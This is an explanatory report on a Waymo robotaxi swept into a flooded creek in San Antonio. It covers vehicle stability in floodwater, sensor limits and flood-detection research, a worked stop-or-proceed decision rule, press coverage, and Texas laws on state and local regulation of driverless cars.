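| Small passenger car | 0.3 m | 0.3 |
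| Large passenger car | 0.4 m | 0.45 |
| Large four-wheel drive | 0.5 m | 0.6 |

The I-PACE is long and heavy enough for the top class, but that class also requires more than 0.22 metres of ground clearance, so it counts as a large passenger car. Its limit at 3 metres per second is 0.15 metres of water, well below the 0.25 metres calculated for poor grip. The limits are deliberately strict, partly so that people who have to abandon a car can still stand in the current. Using the cautious coefficients, Smith and colleagues estimated that the Yaris would stay in place until depth times speed reached about 0.5, above its limit of 0.3. They still advised keeping the limits, because other cars are lighter and real floods surge and carry debris. Azhar also found the Australian curves adequate in *Assessing Vehicle Stability in Flood Water through Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics* (2024), a thesis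 that combined simulations with a 1:14 model.

Kramer and colleagues recommended an even stricter limit for passenger cars used for rescue: no more than 0.30 metres of still water, and less if it is moving, because water can reach the engine or electrical parts and stop a car before it floats.

American warnings to the public are simpler. The City of San Antonio tells residents that 12 to 18 inches of moving water can carry away most vehicles, including SUVs and trucks. Those figures match the table for the I-PACE, in which the car floats in 18 inches of still water and, with poor grip, slides in 12 inches of water moving at 2 metres per second. The match is reassuring but partly luck, because so much depends on k. The National Weather Service's *Turn Around* leaflet gives 12 inches for a small car and 18 to 24 inches for larger vehicles like SUVs, which fits the full-scale tests somewhat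 better.

Some warnings go further than the evidence supports. UNSW's *If it's flooded, forget it* (2024), a popular account of the Australian tests, says a Yaris moves in 15 cm of water flowing at 3.6 km/h, and Victoria SES's *15 to float* campaign tells drivers that a small car can float at that depth. In the tests, dragging the Yaris through 15 cm of water took more than 9,000 newtons, almost as much as dragging it across the bare floor. A current of 3.6 km/h would supply well under a tenth of that force. In their technical report, Smith and colleagues applied the 15 cm figure to the smallest cars in currents of 3 to 4 metres per second (about 11 to 14 km/h).

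They also discouraged drivers from using any of these thresholds to decide whether to cross. Murky water hides its depth from drivers and perhaps from a car's sensors. Even a trained observer has trouble estimating a current's speed, and the road underneath may already have washed away.

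## How the car detected the water and why it kept going

Waymo told NHTSA that its car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The fault therefore probably lies in how the software responded to the water. Waymo has never published an explanation, but the wording of its filings, the physics of the sensors and recent research on flooded roads narrow the possibilities.

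### Detection, judgement and choice

When a car reaches a flooded road, its software has to detect the water, judge whether the car can cross it, and decide whether to stop. Waymo says the car in San Antonio detected the water. It still drove in, so either the judgement or the decision was wrong. Waymo has not said which, and it left the "Description of the cause" field blank in the recall report that NHTSA published.

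Waymo has been more open about other defects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or did both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that moved off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing. In that case, Waymo mentioned design features meant to keep its cars from delaying priority vehicles. So Waymo does distinguish between failing to recognise something and giving it the wrong priority, and has told the regulator about both. The blank field in the flood filing may only mean that its engineers had not finished their analysis.

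In its description of the defect, Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a potentially untraversable flooded lane. This implies that the cars stop on slower roads, or at least do so more reliably. Because a road's speed limit affects the risk of stopping but not the depth of the water, the description suggests that the fault lay in how the cars decided whether to stop rather than in how they judged the water.

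The evidence is not conclusive, because a car on a faster road also has less time to examine the water. Its software might first classify a flood as possibly impassable, then reclassify it as shallow as the car drives in. Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" fits either account. Engineers may also have applied that description afterwards, when they reviewed the car's logs.

Late detection is a less likely explanation. A car that detects water too late will still be braking when it enters, but Waymo wrote that this one "proceeded" and described the defect as a failure to stop, not as late braking. Waymo probably based that description on more than one car. ABC7 News reported that the company reviewed other flooded-road scenarios after the loss and found room for improvement.

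### Cameras, lidar and radar over water

A camera registers water through its colour, texture and reflections. A flooded road can look flat and brown, or it can reflect the sky or headlights, much as wet asphalt does. Muddy water also hides the road beneath it, so the image of the water itself doesn't directly show how deep it is.

Lidar can measure a distance only if some of its light comes back. *Seeing is Deceiving*, a 2025 paper on lidar spoofing, explains that a rough surface such as dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor, while a smooth surface such as a wet road reflects it like a mirror.

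A car's lidar hits the road at a shallow angle, which makes this worse. A pulse from a sensor 2 metres above the ground reaches the road 30 metres ahead at less than 4 degrees to the surface. If the water is smooth, most of the light reflects away from the car. *InvRGB+L* (2025) compared lidar scans of a glossy whiteboard and a matt wall. The wall returned a roughly uniform signal, while the whiteboard returned a strong one only where the beam hit it head-on, which never happens when a lidar on a car's roof scans the road ahead.

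Water also absorbs some of the light. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, includes layers of water on asphalt that absorb laser energy and leave gaps where the ground should be, so a flood may appear as a hole in the car's three-dimensional model. But the catalogue also lists dark materials as a cause of weak echoes, so a hole doesn't prove there is water. Rain, ripples and mud send some pulses back, but in a muddy flood these come mostly from the water's surface, not the road below.

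Radar has a similar limitation. The radio waves that car radars typically use penetrate less than a millimetre into water, and smooth water reflects them forwards when they hit it at a shallow angle. Radar works much better from directly above. *Cost-Effective Radar Sensors for Field-Based Water Level Monitoring with Sub-Centimeter Accuracy* (2026) describes using it as a cheap, weatherproof gauge that measures the distance down to the water's surface. This gives the water's level, but calculating its depth also requires the height of the ground underneath.

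### Tests on flooded roads

Little research has been published on detecting floods from a moving car. *Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (2026), a paper on off-road vehicles, notes that few studies cover real-time detection on the limited computers that vehicles carry. The best public test comes from Queensland University of Technology, where Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026), in *FRED*, collected about 5,340 samples of camera, lidar and position data at five sites around Brisbane, mostly after a major flood in early 2025. A driver took a sensor-equipped Renault Zoe as close to the water as was safe, and the team returned months later to record the same roads when dry.

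They then tested several models that mark the water in a picture. The score was the overlap between the marked area and the actual water, as a percentage of the total area covered by either, with 100 being perfect. One model, with a component designed to pick out reflections, scored 86.9 at the site that supplied its training images but only 6.9 to 31.1 at the other four sites. V-Flood, a model built to measure urban flooding from video, scored 19.4 to 43.4 across all five.

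The models missed much of the water at a distance, when a car would still have room to stop, and detected it better close up. They also falsely detected water on dry roads with shadows or uneven surfaces. Malone and colleagues warned that these errors could cause phantom braking, where a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there.

None of these models is Waymo's, and the company has far more data and better hardware than a university team. The results show that the problem is hard, but they don't show how well Waymo's car handled it. The San Antonio car detected the water, so *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) goes too far in calling current perception systems in autonomous vehicles "largely blind to standing water". The paper also says these systems cannot estimate the water's depth, which may be true of Waymo's cars, since the company has not said that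 they do.

Waymo's own publications contain little on flooding. In February 2026, two months before the loss, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a system that generates artificial camera and lidar data for testing its driving software. One demonstration showed a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Waymo's engineers had evidently considered flooded streets, but this one was a slow road under still water, which does not carry a car away. Waymo did not say in the announcement whether the driving software ever had to stop at the simulated flood, or whether the artificial lidar data reproduced the missing echoes that real water causes.

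### Estimating depth from a picture

Depth matters more than the presence of water, and most image-based methods estimate it from objects of known size. *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation* (Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor, 2025) describes FloodVision, a system built around GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose AI model. The model finds an object such as a car, a pedestrian or a fire hydrant and estimates its height and the fraction of it that is under water. Multiplying the two gives a first estimate of depth. The system then looks up the standard heights of parts near the waterline, such as a bumper or a knee, and the model estimates the depth again.

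The second step cut the average error from 15.6 to 8.75 cm on 654 photographs that residents of the New York area had submitted. The error was measured against the residents' own estimates, so some of it may be theirs. On a slippery road, the I-PACE in the earlier calculation starts to slide in 0.40 metres of water at a current of 1 metre per second, and in 0.31 metres at 2 metres per second. An error of about 9 cm is large for this purpose because it equals the difference between those depths, and a photograph gives little idea of the current.

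Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026) trained an AI model to measure flood depth to the centimetre, using about 610,000 images from a video-game engine in which they could set the depth exactly. On other images from the same engine, its average error was 0.40 cm. The images showed depths up to 40 cm, just below the depth at which an I-PACE is calculated to float, and errors grew as the water approached 40 cm and covered the wheel arches. On 300 photographs of real floods, a smaller version of the model was 98.62 per cent accurate, compared with 86.61 per cent for an earlier system that sorts depths into broad categories. This is strong evidence that the method works outside the simulator, but it does not show that the method can measure real floods to the nearest centimetre.

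Both systems depend heavily on other objects in the picture. Fuad and colleagues attribute much of their accuracy to scenes with several vehicles, whose wheels give the model more than one reading of the same water. A robotaxi that is the first to reach a dark, empty dip in the road has no other vehicles to use as a reference.

The newest of these systems, HydroReasoner, sorts floodwater into four levels: none, under 15 cm, 15 to 30 cm, and over 30 cm. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring*, tested it on 1,000 street camera images from Tianjin, China, a city not in its training data. It chose the right level for 87.6 per cent of them. Three general-purpose models without special training scored lower, with Grok 4 at 82.0 per cent, Gemini 3 at 81.0 and GPT-5 at 75.9. When two human specialists labelled the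 images, most of their disagreements were about whether the water was above or below 30 cm, about the depth at which a moderate current starts to move an I-PACE.

HydroReasoner detected 99 per cent of the floods deeper than 15 cm. That figure and its overall accuracy suggest that it raised false alarms on about 8 per cent of the shallower or unflooded scenes. Half of those scenes contained light flooding, so the rate on dry streets would probably be lower, but a taxi passes so many dry streets that even a low rate could produce many false alarms.

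Zhou and colleagues' system is also too slow to run in a moving car. It took 7.6 seconds to process one image, or 4.3 seconds with a compressed version. A car doing 40 mph covers about 77 metres in 4.3 seconds. They designed the system to monitor a road network, where a delay of a few seconds hardly matters. A car would need a much faster version, or would have to receive the result from a camera already monitoring the road.

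### Maps, gauges and weather alerts

A detailed map can supply the missing height of the road. Still water is level, so if the car can find the edge of the flood and look up the road's height there, it has the height of the whole surface. The depth at any other point is

depth = height of the water's edge − mapped height of the road

On a road that descends at 4 per cent, for example, water that begins 12 metres before the lowest point is about 0.48 metres deep at the bottom. That is enough to float an I-PACE, although the water is only 4 cm deep one metre in. Malone and colleagues recorded dry roads partly so that others could develop methods based on maps. It is not publicly known whether Waymo uses one. Such methods are less reliable in a current, which can tilt the water's surface or wash away the mapped road.

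A fixed gauge at a low-water crossing avoids much of this difficulty. Engineers can measure the height of the road once, and the gauge can then send the water depth to every car before it arrives. This helps only at crossings with a gauge and a working connection.

Weather alerts cover much larger areas and don't show whether a particular street is flooded, but a company can use them to judge when to be suspicious. After flash floods caught several Waymos in Atlanta in May 2026, the company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that National Weather Service alerts are "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring, and that the flooding there began before any alert. In San Antonio on 20 April, the warnings came first and had covered part of the service area since early afternoon.

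Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Weather forecasts would not help in that case, so the car would have to rely on its own sensors unless someone reported the flood first.

### A rule for stopping

A car could avoid every flood by stopping for every sign of water, but it would then stop constantly. A simple rule compares the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the car cannot safely cross the water. It should stop when

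p × (loss from entering) > (1 − p) × (loss from a needless stop)

Here "loss from entering" means the harm done if the water turns out to be impassable. The left side is the expected loss from driving on, and the right side is the expected loss from stopping. Rearranged, the rule is to stop whenever p is greater than

(loss from a needless stop) / (loss from a needless stop + loss from entering)

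Losing a car is much worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, so this threshold is usually low. If entering impassable water is 500 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is impassable is above 0.2 per cent.

The value of p depends on the weather as well as the sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that one stretch of road in 10,000 is impassable on a rainy day, and that the software flags 99 per cent of impassable stretches and 1 per cent of the others. Among a million stretches, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so a flagged stretch would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being impassable. If one stretch in 100 were impassable during a flash flood, the same software would correctly flag 9,900 and wrongly flag another 9,900, and p would be 50 per cent.

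The table applies the rule to both days. The loss from entering the water is still 1,000 units. The loss from a needless stop is 2 units on a quiet street and 20 on a 40 mph road. These numbers are also invented.

| Situation when the software flags water | p | Expected loss from driving on | Expected loss from stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, ordinary rain | 1% | 10 | 2 | Stop |
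| 40 mph road, ordinary rain | 1% | 10 | 20 | Drive on |
| 40 mph road, flash flood | 50% | 500 | 10 | Stop |

In the first two rows, the car stops on slower roads and continues on faster ones, which matches the pattern in Waymo's filing. The last row shows why continuing would still have been a mistake on 20 April. If Waymo's software compared the risks in roughly this way, it either gave too little weight to the storm or underestimated the harm of entering the water.

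This is an inference, and Waymo has not disclosed whether its software uses any such rule. Driving software can also learn how to behave from examples, without anyone setting explicit values for each outcome. The trade-off would still exist, but it would be implicit in the training data and harder for engineers to inspect. Passengers would also increase the loss from entering. If that loss were 100,000 units, the rule would favour stopping in all three rows. There is no indication that Waymo's software takes more risks with an empty car.

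### Why the speed of the road could matter

Stopping from a higher speed takes much more room. The braking distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g gravitational acceleration. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, and with an assumed μ of 0.4 for a wet road, a car needs about 41 metres to brake. If the system takes half a second to respond, the total is about 50 metres. From 20 mph the total is only about 15 metres. A gentle stop from 40 mph, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, takes nearly 90 metres with the same delay.

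A car on a 40 mph road may therefore have to decide what to do while the water is still 50 to 90 metres away, where sensors have the most trouble detecting it. From a height of 2 metres, a lidar beam reaches the road 50 metres ahead at an angle of little more than 2 degrees. On the lidar used in Brisbane, neighbouring beams were 0.7 degrees apart, so the next beam down would have hit the road about 12 metres closer. The beams on Waymo's lidar are probably closer together, but the same geometry applies.

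A needless stop is also more dangerous on a faster road. The driver behind may not expect it, and a car travelling at 40 mph has about two and a half times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. Such roads may also have fewer places to pull over. Waymo had another reason to avoid blocking traffic, because its stationary cars had added to the gridlock in San Francisco. Engineers might naturally set a higher threshold of certainty for stopping on a fast road, or a system trained on human driving might learn one.

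This explanation is weaker because the San Antonio car had already slowed. Traffic behind it would have slowed too or gone round, and the car would have needed less distance to stop. At 10 mph, under the same assumptions, a car can stop in about 5 metres. Much of the extra danger of stopping on a 40 mph road might have gone by the time the car reached the water. The size of that reduction depends on the car's speed at the water's edge, which Waymo has not released.

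Another possibility is that the software responded to the flood as if it were a large puddle. Slowing without stopping is the right response to a thin layer of water. Fuad and colleagues cite research in which a 1 mm film of water cut tyre grip by up to 61 per cent at highway speeds. Slowing down reduces that danger, but it does little good in water deep enough to float the car. A system with a well-tested response to puddles but no firm rule for when a puddle becomes a flood would behave much as Waymo described.

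### The Waymo that stopped on North Lamar

A Waymo in Austin appears to have made the opposite mistake. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* is based on a viewer's video of the car stopped in a lane of North Lamar Boulevard, just south of 5th Street, with water over the road. Other vehicles had to go around it. Wilkins writes in *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* that the water was a small puddle under an overpass and that the car would not enter it.

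The station called the water the "apparent" cause of the stop, and Waymo did not respond to its request for comment, so the car may have stopped for another reason. If it did stop for the water, it probably didn't need to, because there seems to have been very little. The stop blocked a lane of a busy road, but nobody reported an injury or a damaged car, so this was the less harmful kind of mistake under the stopping rule.

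A stricter rule would produce more stops like this one. Better information about the water would reduce both kinds of error, and the car could get some of it by watching other traffic. If several ordinary cars have just driven through with the water well below their wheel hubs, it is probably shallow, and a waiting car could revise p. But a lorry's safe crossing is weak evidence that an I-PACE can cross safely, and a flood can rise between one vehicle and the next.

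Wilkins describes a second video from the same storm, in southeast Austin, in which at least two Waymos made the more familiar mistake of driving into a flooded stretch of road, then stopped in the water. A car that stops there blocks the road and is still exposed if the water rises. The three cars may have had different views of the water or been on different types of road, but together their behavior suggests that Waymo's problem was not simply a general setting that was too bold or too timid.

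### Press accounts of the failure

According to Waymo's filing, the car detected the floodwater and registered it as potentially impassable. This contradicts several news sites that described the defect as an inability to recognise a flood. The Slop, a minor news site, wrote that the system "could not distinguish between a drivable road and a waterway", but it also reported that the car slowed for standing water, which the car probably would not have done if it had classed the road as clear.

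Da Costa, in *Waymo Issues Recall Over Flood Detection Failure*, makes the narrower claim that the software could not tell puddles from deadly floods. That would mean the software misjudged the water after detecting it. Waymo's wording is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, and the headline's "detection failure" conflicts with the filing. Carscoops came closest to the filing, reporting that the sensors detected the water but the system kept going.

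Waymo's public statement was vaguer than its filing. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had found an "area of improvement regarding untraversable flooded lanes specific to higher-speed roadways", according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). A reader could easily conclude from this that the cars needed to get better at detecting floodwater.

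In a later case, a Waymo may have failed to detect floodwater. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, said the Waymo she was riding in during the May flood in Atlanta entered a flooded road at normal speed. If the car did not slow because it had not detected the water, Waymo would have a second fault to correct, which a stricter stopping rule would not fix.

### Human drivers at the same kind of water

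It is hard to say whether a human driver would have done better. The San Antonio Fire Department's 24 high-water calls during the April storm do not show how many drivers reached a flooded road and turned around, so there is no human failure rate to compare with Waymo's.

A single loss is too little to support a rate for comparing Waymo with human drivers. Waymo lost one car that day from a San Antonio fleet of between dozens and perhaps a few hundred, while there were about two dozen calls in a city of about 1.5 million people. That crude comparison does not favour the robotaxis, but they spend far more hours on the road than private cars, and many residents probably stayed at home after the alerts. A fair test would count how often human drivers and Waymos reached similar water, and how often each drove in.

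## The response in San Antonio and the limits of the city's power

Waymo chose to stop carrying passengers in San Antonio after the flood and had not resumed service by 10 May. Texas law gave the city no power to order a suspension, and the state's new permit system for driverless vehicles did not yet apply.

### The pause and the recovery of the car

The suspension came in the middle of Fiesta, the city's busiest festival. On Tuesday 21 April, Koithan, an editor at the San Antonio Current, quoted Waymo as saying it had "temporarily paused our local operations" because of the flooding and was monitoring road conditions. The company was working with local authorities to recover the car but had not done so by that evening, when it told FOX 7 Austin that it had no date for restarting the service. Neither report makes clear whether Waymo had found the car by then.

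Waymo's explanation for the pause changed over the following week. It first cited the flooding and the state of the roads. By 28 April the roads were no longer the obstacle, and Waymo said it was reviewing its San Antonio operations and would resume "soon". According to Clayton, the company had also said it would re-evaluate how its cars respond to flood-prone areas and severe weather alerts before carrying riders again.

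Recovering the car took most of Friday 24 April, four days after the flood swept it away, according to the Express-News article that Government Technology republished. Waymo decided to recall its software the same day. San Antonio Park Police let Waymo onto the trail along Salado Creek near Pletz Park, presumably because ordinary traffic can't use it. Nobody has published an account of how the crew got the car out, what condition it was in, or whether Waymo could still read the data on board.

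Waymo said it had recovered the car "in coordination with local emergency teams" and thanked the city's first responders for their hard work. The San Antonio Fire Department told the Express-News that it was not involved, and the only help the city described was access to a trail. Both accounts can be true, because Park Police officers are arguably a local emergency team and Waymo may have been thanking the city for its work during the storm as a whole. But Waymo's statement would probably lead readers to picture a joint operation.

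By 28 April, Waymos were driving around San Antonio again, although the app offered no rides. The company described the drives as "validation testing with trained specialists in the car". A specialist can take over if the software makes a mistake, so these tests carried less risk than normal service. They could have included low-water crossings and other places that flood, but Waymo did not publish its routes or results. Dry-weather drives would have revealed little about how the cars behaved when they reached floodwater.

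On 10 May, Clayton reported that Waymo expected to resume service that week, but Karlis (2026), in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters swept away*, reported the return of riders on 17 September.

### What the city did and recorded

In March, before the flood, a city spokesman told the Texas Tribune that San Antonio's police and fire departments had received training and quick-reference guides on driverless cars, the San Antonio Current later reported. The material covered what to do when a car stops responding, how to reach the company for immediate help, and how to direct cars away from an emergency scene.

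That training helps when a car has stopped in the wrong place. In Austin in March, a driverless car stopped in the road and briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. An officer who knew whom to call could have shortened that delay. The training would have helped in San Antonio on 20 April only if someone had been near the car before it reached the water, and no witness has come forward publicly.

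The police may hold the best independent record of the loss, but they have not made one public, and no news report since the Express-News's request describes one. It isn't clear whether an officer wrote a report that night, since nobody was hurt and the police may have first heard about the car from Waymo.

City officials said little in public about the service. One declined to comment for the San Antonio Current's article on the case, and no published account names a council member or other city official who asked Waymo for changes, though some may have asked privately. The city could ask Waymo to avoid certain crossings or to stop driving during flash flood warnings. Waymo had good reason to listen because it wanted to expand there, but it was free to refuse.

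### Why San Antonio could not suspend the service

In 2017, the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 2205, which banned cities from regulating driverless cars. The current wording, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions on Regulation of the Operation of Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), bars the state's political subdivisions, which include cities and counties, from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on driverless cars or their software. A franchise lets a private business use a city's streets, usually under conditions, so it would have been an obvious way to control a taxi service.

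The phrase "other regulation" is broad and would very probably cover an order for Waymo to stop carrying passengers, a rule against driving empty cars in a storm, or a list of crossings closed only to robotaxis. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a page for residents, says, "Cities in Texas cannot regulate autonomous vehicles."

The city could still close a flooded street to everyone, and its police could enforce the same traffic laws against a Waymo as against any other car. Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) explains that, for traffic enforcement, the 2017 law treated the owner of a driving system as the vehicle's operator when the system was engaged, even with nobody inside. In principle, an officer could therefore have cited Waymo on 20 April, but this would have required evidence of a traffic offence, such as driving past a barricade. No account mentions a barricade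 at the scene.

The Senate passed the 2017 bill 31 to 0, and a House committee approved it 10 to 1, according to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017). Representatives of General Motors and Waymo testified in favour, and no witness testified against it. Supporters argued that companies needed "regulatory certainty" to test their cars in Texas. Some opponents thought even this law might hold back a new technology and preferred to let the market regulate itself. Others wanted higher insurance requirements, in case a small company could not pay for the damage its cars caused. The summary contains no argument on behalf of the cities.

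The ban probably made little difference to riders in the weeks after the flood, because Waymo had already stopped the service. It mattered more before the car was swept away and before service resumed, because the city could not order the cars off the road while the warnings were in force on 20 April or set conditions for their return. It is unclear whether San Antonio would have used either power. Waymo had access to the same public warnings as the city, so a local order would have helped only if officials had acted on them sooner than the company did.

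### The state permit that began in May 2026

In 2025 the Legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before they carry passengers or goods in vehicles with no human driver. The law kept the ban on city regulation but removed a matching ban on state agencies. State agencies still may not discriminate against automated vehicles relative to other types.

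The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply at once. TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which adopted the new rules, made them effective on 27 February 2026 and set 28 May as the earliest date on which companies could be required to comply. According to TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), the department began accepting applications on 21 April. By coincidence, that was the day after Waymo lost its car. Waymo therefore did not yet need state authorization on the night of the flood, and TxDMV had none to suspend.

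Legislators passed the law behind the new system in 2025, and TxDMV adopted its rules before Waymo opened to the public in San Antonio. Some coverage in June 2026 still made the system look like a response to recent incidents. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentioned the April flood near the start, along with a Waymo that had tried to drive the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the rules to cars that had blocked first responders.

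The application requires a company to list its vehicles and acknowledge in writing that each one meets six conditions. As set out in TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, each vehicle must:

- be capable of obeying Texas traffic law;
- carry a recording device;
- have a driving system that complies with federal law;
- be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if that system fails;
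- have a Texas title and registration;
- have the required insurance.

The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how police, firefighters and medical crews should deal with its vehicles. The authorization costs nothing and does not expire. A company that carries passengers or goods without it commits a Class B misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

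None of the six conditions concerns weather or flooding. The requirement for a minimal risk condition comes closest, but it applies when the driving system fails. In San Antonio, the system was apparently still working and had detected no failure when it drove the car into the water, so the requirement would not obviously have changed its behaviour.

Companies also self-certify their vehicles. According to FOX 4's *Poll*, a June 2026 report on Texans' views of driverless cars, TxDMV accepts a written statement that the vehicles meet the conditions. The department does not give the cars a driving test. When a member of the public asked for one during the consultation on the rules, TxDMV replied that testing was outside its authority.

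### What Austin and Dallas asked for

In 2025, Austin and Dallas each sought a larger role in written comments on TxDMV's draft rules. The agency received nine written comments in total, none of them from San Antonio or from Waymo under its own name.

Austin's request for emergency "exclusion zones" was the most relevant to what later happened in San Antonio. The city wanted companies to provide a phone number and email address that its emergency staff could use at any hour to help keep driverless cars out of an area. During a flood, staff could have reported a rising creek and asked the company to clear the surrounding streets, without waiting for a car to send an alert, though a quick response would not have been guaranteed.

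Austin also asked for data on each company's routes, collisions, fleet size and operating limits. Dallas wanted applicants to supply their crash history and evidence that they had coordinated with local groups. TxDMV believed the Legislature had not given it authority to impose these requirements or exclusion zones, so it rejected the requests without ruling on whether the measures would make the roads safer.

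Austin wanted companies to report major changes to their operating scope, but TxDMV replied that the law does not expressly require this. A company might still have to update its paperwork if a change affected one of the six conditions or its emergency plan. Otherwise, it could presumably restrict its cars in bad weather, as Waymo did on 20 April, or lift the restrictions later, without telling the department.

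TxDMV did accept one small point from Austin, clarifying that adding a vehicle to a fleet is a change a company must report within 30 days.

### When the state can suspend a permit

TxDMV can act against an authorization on safety grounds only if the vehicle is not in "safe operational condition" and its operation endangers the public. Operation counts as endangering the public only if it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. TxDMV tells the public that it is unlikely to take administrative action in less serious cases.

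Even then, the department cannot suspend a company on the spot. The steps below follow Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| TxDMV sends a notice with its evidence and the penalty it intends to impose | No fixed deadline |
| The company corrects the problem and certifies how it did so | A "reasonable period", which TxDMV may extend |
| If the company fails to do this, TxDMV issues a decision | No fixed deadline |
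| The company may ask TxDMV to review the decision | 10 days |
| TxDMV makes a final determination, and any suspension takes effect | 10 days from the request |
| The company may ask for a hearing | 10 days from the final determination |
| The State Office of Administrative Hearings hears the case | 60 days from the final determination |

If the company does not request a review, the decision becomes final on the 11th day. If it requests one on the tenth day and TxDMV uses all the time it is allowed, the suspension starts 20 days after the decision. The time allowed for corrections is additional. If the hearing is not held in time, the company automatically gets its authorization back. This procedure might keep a persistently dangerous company off the road, but it is far too slow for a flash flood that rises and falls within a day.

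TxDMV can suspend a company faster over missing paperwork. It can demand updated documents within five days and suspend the company immediately if it fails to provide them. When Dallas called for a quick way to suspend unsafe operators, the department pointed to this power and said it could use it when it suspected a safety problem. But the documents are largely the company's own assurances, so a company could meet the demand by promptly sending a new signed statement, even if its cars were driving unsafely.

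If the rules had been in force on 20 April, TxDMV would have had a plausible case against Waymo, though not an easy one. The company told federal regulators that its software had a defect. Nobody was hurt, so the department would have had to show that serious injury was likely. It could have argued that water strong enough to carry off an empty car could also drown passengers. Waymo could have answered that it had already stopped carrying riders and restricted where its cars drove. The law allows a company to correct a problem with "operational measures" as well as software changes, so those restrictions might have been enough to avoid a suspension.

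There is no public sign that the state acted on the case. TxDMV's 2 June announcement, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), introduced an online complaint form and a public tool for checking whether a company is authorized, but neither it nor the department's page on the programme mentions the flood. TxDMV sends its notices to the company concerned, so it could have contacted Waymo without the public learning of it.

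### The case for local control

Cooper Lohr, senior policy analyst for transportation safety at the non-profit Consumer Reports, criticised the Texas approach after the flood. He told the San Antonio Current that companies "should be able to demonstrate that those vehicles can follow the law" before using public roads, a much higher standard than a signed acknowledgement. He also objected to states that have weak rules but still tie "the hands of municipalities", because local police deal with the cars most often.

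Consumer Reports had made a fuller version of this argument two months before the flood. Its *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* (2026) called for independent checks of companies' safety claims, including whether a system can handle "challenging environmental conditions", and for a national database of near misses, hard braking and similar events, not only severe crashes. Such a database might have been useful in San Antonio, where a Waymo had got stuck in floodwater two weeks before the loss and few people seem to have noticed.

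The group's polls suggest that many Americans share its views. In January 2026 it asked what consequences robotaxi operators should face for repeatedly violating traffic laws. That is the San Antonio Current's paraphrase, and the exact wording of the question may have differed. The newspaper reported three of the answers:

- 52 per cent said a company should not be allowed to operate until it could prove that it had resolved the problem;
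- 26 per cent favoured limits on where the cars could drive, such as keeping them out of school zones;
- 1 per cent wanted no consequences.

These figures don't account for 21 per cent of respondents. The newspaper presented the results as support for penalties when cars malfunction, which is broader than the question it paraphrased. A single drive into floodwater is a serious malfunction, but not clearly a repeated traffic violation. The poll was also national and taken before the flood, so it can't show what people in San Antonio wanted afterwards.

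In an older poll, from December 2024, Consumer Reports found that 52 per cent of US adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how driverless cars could use local roads. Another 21 per cent did not, and 27 per cent took neither side. The match with the newer poll's 52 per cent is a coincidence, and only the older poll measured support for local authority. Its question also fits Texas badly, because it asked whether local governments should "keep" a power that Texas cities had lost seven years earlier.

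The flood adds a practical argument to these general ones. San Antonio's fire department knows which crossings flood and how often people need rescue there. A city official could use that knowledge to make a short list of places robotaxis should avoid in heavy rain. Waymo could follow the list voluntarily, but nobody in the city had the authority to require it.

### The case for statewide rules

After the flood, Waymo did not argue about the city's power to regulate it. It declined an interview with the San Antonio Current and said in a statement that the pause would help it evaluate the incident and improve its local operations. Its support for the 2017 bill is better evidence of its position on city rules.

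The main argument for a single set of rules is that cars cross city boundaries. Alamo Heights, which Waymo serves, is a separate municipality surrounded by San Antonio, so a short trip can pass through two jurisdictions. If each had its own permit and list of forbidden roads, a company would have to satisfy both. In 2025, May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company, asked TxDMV to guard against overlapping or conflicting rules from other agencies. The department replied that the Legislature had already dealt with this by barring local regulation. Several companies and two industry associations supported the department's draft rules.

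This is a good argument against dozens of different vehicle standards, but a weaker one against letting cities clear an area for a few hours. Cities already close flooded roads to human drivers without causing much confusion. Texas could keep its statewide permit and still let cities declare temporary exclusion zones under a common procedure.

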